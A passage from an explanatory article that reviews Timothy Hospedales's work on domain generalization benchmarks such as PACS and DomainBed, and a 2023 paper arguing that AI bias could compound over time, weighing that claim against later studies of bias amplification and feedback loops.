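| Ordinary training, AlexNet | 63.30 | 63.13 | 87.70 | 54.07 | 67.05 |
| Low-rank method, AlexNet | 62.86 | 66.97 | 89.50 | 57.51 | 69.21 |
| MLDG, AlexNet | 66.23 | 66.88 | 88.00 | 58.96 | 70.01 |
| Ordinary training, ResNet-50 (DomainBed) | 88.1 | 78.0 | 97.8 | 79.1 | 85.7 |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attributed the result in the last row to a larger network, varied training images and careful tuning. They did not test the low-rank method or Feature-Critic, and they acknowledged that other methods might still outperform ordinary training if given the same improvements. A few months before DomainBed, Hospedales's group had repeated in *Sequential Learning for Domain Generalization* (2020) that ordinary training, the obvious baseline, often beat published methods.

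Hospedales replied in 2022 with Da Li and Henry Gouk. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, broadly defended ordinary training and tried to explain why it is hard to beat. They proved that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$,

$$L \le \hat{L} + 2\,(\mathcal{R}_{mn} + \mathcal{R}_{n}) + 3\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{m}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where $L$ is the expected loss on unseen domains, $\hat{L}$ the loss on the training data, $n$ the number of training domains and $m$ the number of examples in each. The terms $\mathcal{R}$ measure how flexible the model is, that is, how easily it could fit pure noise. More images in each domain reduce $\mathcal{R}_{mn}$, but $\mathcal{R}_{n}$ and most of the last term shrink only when the number of domains grows. A model can therefore overfit to its domains as well as to its images, and one meant for new domains should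 be simpler. For PACS itself the bound guarantees nothing. With three training domains and 90% confidence, the last term alone is above 2, and the loss cannot exceed 1.

The experiments support the qualitative point. Li and colleagues trained simple linear classifiers on features from an already trained network, so that they could test the full range of the one setting that controls flexibility. On all six datasets, the best setting for unseen domains allowed less flexibility than the best setting for familiar ones. They concluded that specialised methods succeed or fail largely because they make a model more or less flexible, which careful tuning can also do.

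The two papers disagree about how to choose a model's settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got better results by tuning on images set aside from the training domains than by holding out a whole domain (85.7% against 83.3% for ordinary training on PACS). Li and colleagues found the reverse, with 74.3% on PACS from a held-out domain and 70.6% from set-aside images. They called their result decisive and blamed the earlier one on too few trials. Their result is convincing for linear classifiers, but they did not show that holding out a domain works better for full networks, which have many more settings.

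Other researchers have studied why the specialised methods disappoint. Many of these methods try to make a network's features look the same in every domain. According to *Failure Modes of Domain Generalization Algorithms* (2021), most of them achieve this on the training domains, but often not on new ones. Ordinary training can also be the wrong choice in principle. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives the example of two models. One is wrong 30% of the time in every domain, while the other is never wrong in half of the domains and wrong 50% of the time in the rest. Ordinary training selects the second because its average error is lower, which is a problem if the domains are hospitals or, in questions of fairness, groups of people.

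Papers on some specialised methods report clear gains. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that a method using learned transformations between styles averaged 85.6% on PACS, nearly two points above its competitors, and was nearly seven points above them on sketches. That average is no higher than the 85.7% that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got from ordinary training with their better tuning method.

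### Are the domains still unseen?

Even in 2017, one of the four styles, photographs, was not really new to the models, because AlexNet had first trained on photographs from ImageNet. Models now start from far broader collections. CLIP, for example, learned from hundreds of millions of captioned web images to give a picture and its caption similar embeddings. It can classify a picture without any training on the task by finding the class name whose embedding is most similar to the picture's.

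*Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) tested an open version of CLIP on PACS. The model scored 97.0% without training on any PACS images. Ordinary fine-tuning on the three styles not used for testing lowered this to 85.2%, while the best combination of specialised methods raised it to 97.2%. A model that had also trained on the test style scored the same 97.2%, so the benchmark leaves almost no room for improvement. With models like this, specialised methods beat ordinary fine-tuning by a wide margin, but on PACS they do so mostly by preserving what the model had learned in pretraining.

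The model's training data very probably included many drawings. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) sorted the deduplicated images in LAION, the web collection used to train this version of CLIP. At least 7.9% of them, about 16 million, were drawings, paintings and similar depictions. A CLIP model trained only on natural images did much worse on such pictures. These tests used other datasets, but the same objection applies to PACS. It no longer tests how models trained on web images handle unseen domains, and can do so only if researchers control what the models were trained on.

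Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, controlled which styles CLIP models saw in training, using DomainNet, a larger dataset with six styles. Models trained almost entirely on natural images recognised 19.5% of sketches. Adding other styles, but no sketches from the dataset, raised this to 30.1%, and adding sketches of the tested classes as well raised it to 44.3%. Training on varied styles therefore helps with a new one, as Li and colleagues had assumed in 2017, but models still do much worse than when they have seen the style itself.

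Sketches of other classes did not help when those classes were also possible answers in the test. Accuracy was 28.1%, perhaps because the model had learned that every sketch shows one of the classes it had seen sketched. Accuracy rose to 36.9% when the sketches showed classes that were not possible answers.

Researchers still use PACS in harder forms. *OSLoPrompt* (2025) combines a new style with very few labels and with objects from unknown classes. Another approach is to generate training pictures in the missing style. *Diffusion-Based Data Augmentation for Image Recognition* (2026) gave an image generator the names of the style and the class. The generated pictures helped a classifier with only 20 real photographs per class to recognize clip art, paintings and sketches in DomainNet. This is an easier problem than the original, because someone must know the new style in advance and the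 generator must be able to draw it. The gains were small on DomainNet's quick line drawings, where the CLIP models of Kempf and colleagues had also failed.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had doubted that cartoons were a realistic test, because anyone who wants to classify cartoons can label a few. They suggested using medical images from different hospitals or driving in different cities instead. Models still score far below what is possible on the more practical datasets. On Terra Incognita, a set of wildlife photographs from cameras in different places, the best method that Teterwak and colleagues tested scored 58.5%, while a model that had also trained on pictures from the test location scored 92.4%.

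## What has he said about AI fairness and its effects on society?

AI fairness is the aim that a model's decisions or errors should not disadvantage particular groups. In *Fairness in AI and Its Long-Term Implications on Society*, presented at the Stanford Existential Risks Conference, Bohdal, Hospedales and colleagues (2023) argued that unfair AI could become more biased over time and, together with other pressures, contribute to social unrest. The conference version names Ondrej Bohdal, of Edinburgh, and Fazl Barez, of Edinburgh and Oxford, as the primary contributors. It credits Hospedales and Philip Torr, of Oxford, with helping to improve the ideas, so the paper is evidence of what Hospedales endorsed rather than of a position he worked out alone. The University of Edinburgh also lists "Computing Education, Ethics and Social Responsibility" among his research areas, but his profile there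 doesn't set out any views on it.

The four authors wrote about AI already in common use, such as software that screens job applicants, rather than superhuman systems that pursue goals people did not intend. They held that both problems matter.

### Definitions of fairness

Researchers define fairness in several ways. Take a lender that uses a model to decide whom to approve. Let $Y=1$ if an applicant would repay and $\hat{Y}=1$ if the lender approves the loan, and let $A$ be the applicant's group, 0 or 1. Equalized odds requires that

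$$\Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

With $y=1$, this means people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups. With $y=0$, it means people who would default have the same chance of getting a loan by mistake. Equal opportunity is weaker and requires only the $y=1$ condition.

Demographic parity requires the lender to approve the same share of each group, regardless of who would repay. Suppose 80% of one group and 50% of the other would repay, and the lender approves exactly those people. The lender satisfies equalized odds but violates demographic parity, because its approval rates are 80% and 50%. Bohdal and colleagues thought the choice of definition should depend on the application. They also wanted fairness to hold under domain shift, which reflects Hospedales's other research. A medical model that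 is fair at the prestigious American hospitals that supplied its training data should also be fair at ordinary ones.

### From a biased decision to unrest

Bohdal and colleagues begin their argument with decisions that change people's lives. They cite an investigation of American mortgage approvals, which found that applicants of colour were 40 to 80% more likely to be refused than white applicants, and a health-management system that gave black patients the same risk score as white patients who were less sick.

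The results of such decisions then become training data. A model that learns from past hiring may learn an old prejudice and pass it on through the people it selects. In sentencing, the effect is less direct. A biased model gives one group longer sentences, which make it harder to return to ordinary life, so more of the group may reoffend. The next model then trains on records in which the group actually does reoffend more often, and the original bias looks justified.

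Several such systems can disadvantage the same people. Worse medical treatment makes it harder to study or work, and a worse job makes it harder to get credit. Bohdal and colleagues expected institutions to struggle to withdraw them, because budgets are tight, some jobs are hard to fill, and other software comes to depend on the systems. People who see no remedy may protest, and the protests may escalate if there are other stresses. The main stress discussed in the paper is climate change, through effects such as higher food prices.

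They summarised the compounding of bias in a toy model:

$$\text{risk} \sim \beta^t$$

Here $t$ is the time since the first systems came into use, most easily counted in rounds of retraining, and $\beta$ is the factor by which bias grows each round. If $\beta$ is 1, nothing changes. If it is 1.05, ten rounds multiply the risk by $1.05^{10}$, or about 1.63. Hospedales and his co-authors thought $\beta$ was typically above 1, but hoped for systems that would bring it to 1 or below.

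This model isn't based on data, and it assumes that bias grows at the same rate forever. A gap between two groups can't do that, because it can't exceed 100 percentage points. A gap of 20 points that grew by 5% a round would pass that limit in round 33.

### Does bias compound?

The growth rate depends on bias amplification, which occurs when a model's decisions are more biased than its training data. Bohdal and colleagues cite two sources for it, including *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* by Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022). Hall and colleagues took standard sets of small images, randomly divided the classes into "positive" and "negative", and inverted some of the images. Inverted and normal images represented two social groups. In a typical test, they inverted 80% of the negative images and 20% of the positive ones, so a network could score fairly well using only whether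 an image was inverted. They then compared how often the network gave each label to each group with how often images in that group actually had that label.

The networks usually amplified the bias, except when the data had no bias to amplify or when group and label already matched completely, which left no room for amplification. Small and large networks amplified bias more than medium-sized ones. The small ones probably did so because they relied on whatever was easiest to see. Amplification was strongest early in training. When Hall and colleagues swapped the roles of group and label, so that the label was easier to recognise, the networks at first reduced the bias instead.

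So $\beta$ can be below 1, and it depends partly on choices that engineers control. The experiment used artificial biases in two-class problems and trained each network only once, so it can't show what happens over many rounds. It does suggest that bias could be amplified in hiring, because a person's sex or ethnicity may be easier to infer from a job application than how well they would do the job, and the networks amplified bias under that condition.

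Taori and Hashimoto (2023), in *Data Feedback Loops*, studied what happens when models are repeatedly trained on data labelled by earlier models. Their example is a set of photographs of female health workers, two thirds labelled "nurse" and one third "doctor", with nothing in the pictures to tell them apart. A classifier that always picks the more likely label will label every new picture "nurse". If its labels double the size of the dataset, the share of nurses rises from 67% to 83%, and the next model is trained on that larger dataset. A model that instead labels two thirds of the new pictures "nurse" at random keeps the share the same, though its individual labels are less accurate.

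They proved that bias need not grow without limit. Suppose that each round adds $m$ examples labelled by people and $k$ labelled by the current model, and that a model's bias never differs from that of its training data by more than $\delta$. Then, however many rounds there are, the total amplification is at most

$$\frac{m+k}{m}\,\delta$$

If $\delta$ is one percentage point, the limit is two points when people label half of the new examples and ten points when they label one in ten. In the toy model, by contrast, risk eventually reaches any level if the amplification rate is even slightly above 1.

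The theorem assumes that people keep supplying labels like the original ones and that the things to be labelled stay the same. The first assumption may hold for photographs on the internet. The second fails in the sentencing example, where the model's decisions change the people it later assesses. Even where the theorem applies, the limit can be high. In Taori and Hashimoto's experiments, bias stayed stable in ordinary image classification but grew quickly when models labelled what men and women were doing in photographs.

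More recent experiments have studied models that train on text or images from earlier models. Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, found that this can reduce both performance and fairness over generations. Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, measured the change round by round. They trained a small language model on 27,752 professional biographies, then had it write new ones and retrained it on those, five times. They gave each version real people's biographies and asked it to choose between two related occupations, such as nurse and physician. Their index of unfairness combines the squared differences between the model's success rates for men and for women across 28 occupations.

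They tried four versions of the loop. The model either carried on from the previous round or started afresh each time, and it either completed biographies that a person had begun or wrote whole ones after seeing three examples. The index of unfairness changed as follows:

| Version of the loop | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carries on, completes biographies | 13.2 | 15.8 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 20.4 | 19.4 |
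| Carries on, writes whole ones | 13.2 | 16.4 | 18.8 | 15.6 | 13.9 | 13.5 |
| Starts afresh, completes biographies | 13.2 | 17.5 | 17.4 | 14.2 | 18.3 | 17.9 |
| Starts afresh, writes whole ones | 13.2 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 18.2 | 19.7 | 18.9 |

Unfairness was above its starting level in every later round, which supports Bohdal and colleagues on the direction of change, but a constant growth rate fits the results poorly. In the first row, the index grew by about 8% a round on average, but individual rounds ranged from a 5% fall to a 28% rise. In the second row, it rose and then fell nearly back to its starting level. The fall was hardly an improvement, because by then the model's score on a general knowledge test had dropped from 42% to 25%, about what guessing would give.

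Proskurina and colleagues concluded that fairness deteriorates before a model's general ability does. The first round fits this well, since unfairness rose while the knowledge score barely changed. But the largest jump in unfairness came in round four, when the knowledge score had already fallen to 34%. The model had only half a billion weights, which is small by current standards, and almost no new human writing entered the training loop, so a commercial model trained on mixed data might behave differently.

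### When decisions change people

These experiments leave out the most important part of the 2023 argument, in which a decision changes someone's life and so changes the data. *FairSense* (2025), which describes a way to simulate these feedback loops, distinguishes reinforcing loops, which push a system further from where it began, from balancing loops, which resist change. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) simulated police deployment and found that the speed at which fairness changed depended on the algorithm used to predict crime in Baltimore. One algorithm had the slowest change in fairness between neighbourhoods in 75% of the scenarios, but on one measure of racial fairness it was the slowest in only 37.5%.

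Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, worked out a case in lending in which fairer decisions help both sides. In their main example, the lender gains 1 from a repaid loan and loses 5 from a default, so it breaks even on an applicant with a five-in-six chance of repaying. Repaying raises the applicant's credit score by 75 points, defaulting lowers it by 150, and a refusal lowers it by 50. If the lender accepts someone exactly at the break-even point, the score changes on average by

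$$\tfrac{5}{6}\times 75 - \tfrac{1}{6}\times 150 = +37.5$$

The same person would have lost 50 points if refused. Accepting people slightly below the break-even point therefore costs the lender little now and gives it better customers later.

They tested this on American credit data. The rule that was best for the lender in the short run required a score of about 655 from Black applicants. When they measured fairness by the refusal rate of the worse-off group, any rule that kept this threshold above about 580 was a poor choice, because once scores had changed, some fairer rule was better for the lender or the applicants and worse for neither. White applicants faced the same threshold as before. But when the aim was instead to equalise the two groups' refusal rates, the rule also raised the threshold for white applicants, and the lender did best by ignoring fairness.

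In the same paper, Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which scores could only fall, and judged the lender on how many of its decisions were correct. The lender's accuracy improved as Black applicants became less creditworthy, because more of its refusals then counted as correct. A system can therefore look more accurate because it has harmed people, a warning that also applies to the sentencing example. The study covers a single round of decisions, so it supports the claim that decisions reshape the data but doesn't show that the harm compounds.

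The claim that unfairness could lead to unrest has much weaker support. Bohdal and colleagues cite psychological research that links unfair treatment to radicalization, and say that inequality and marginalization were probably factors in the French Revolution, the Indian independence movement and the Arab Spring. They also cite research on the drought that preceded Syria's 2011 uprising. None of these cases involved AI. Because they all ended in upheaval, they also can't show how often marginalized groups live under similar conditions without revolting. The paper doesn't estimate how much biased software would add to existing grievances. They present unrest as a risk, and on this evidence it is only a possibility.

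### Remedies

Engineers have many methods for reducing bias. Some show the model more examples from small groups, and others train it to produce embeddings that don't reveal which group a person belongs to. Gohar, Tang and colleagues (2024) warn in *Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* that such standard methods may not achieve fairness over time. Bohdal and colleagues were more concerned that most of these methods fail when the data change.

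For this they relied partly on MEDFAIR, a set of tests for fairness in medical imaging that Yongshuo Zong, Yongxin Yang and Hospedales published in 2023. It tests models on familiar data and data from a new source. According to Bohdal and colleagues, MEDFAIR showed that domain generalization methods could compete with methods designed for fairness. But they did not expect too much from domain generalization, since DomainBed had shown that many such methods do no better than ordinary training. They thought adapting a trained model to each new place with unlabelled local data was more promising. Bohdal, Da Li and Hospedales had already developed methods of this kind that need no further training on the device.

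They first recommended research towards a "science of iterative bias amplification", with simulators that follow a system through many rounds of training instead of one. Several of the later studies described above do roughly this, although none cites the 2023 paper as its starting point.

They also called for new basic datasets, including synthetic ones, that developers could use to train fair models from the start. Experiments by Proskurina and colleagues show the danger in synthetic data, but they used a model's own unfiltered output, whereas Bohdal and colleagues meant data that people design to represent unbiased outcomes. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) raise a broader objection in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*. They doubt that careful choice of data can ensure fairness in a general-purpose model, because nobody knows in advance all the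 ways people will use it, and researchers understand little about how training choices affect fairness in use. They would prefer that companies disclose whom they supply and that they test their systems in use. The objection is weaker for a model with one purpose, such as screening mortgage applications.

Bohdal and colleagues suggested that governments require a person to be involved in critical decisions and allow institutions to buy only systems that have been extensively tested for bias. They also wanted outside audits and continued monitoring once a system is in use. Raman and colleagues found that regulation still mostly addresses acute risks from particular models or systems rather than harms that build up across society. The European Union's AI Act, for example, contains provisions against discrimination, but its criteria for high-risk systems emphasise health and safety.
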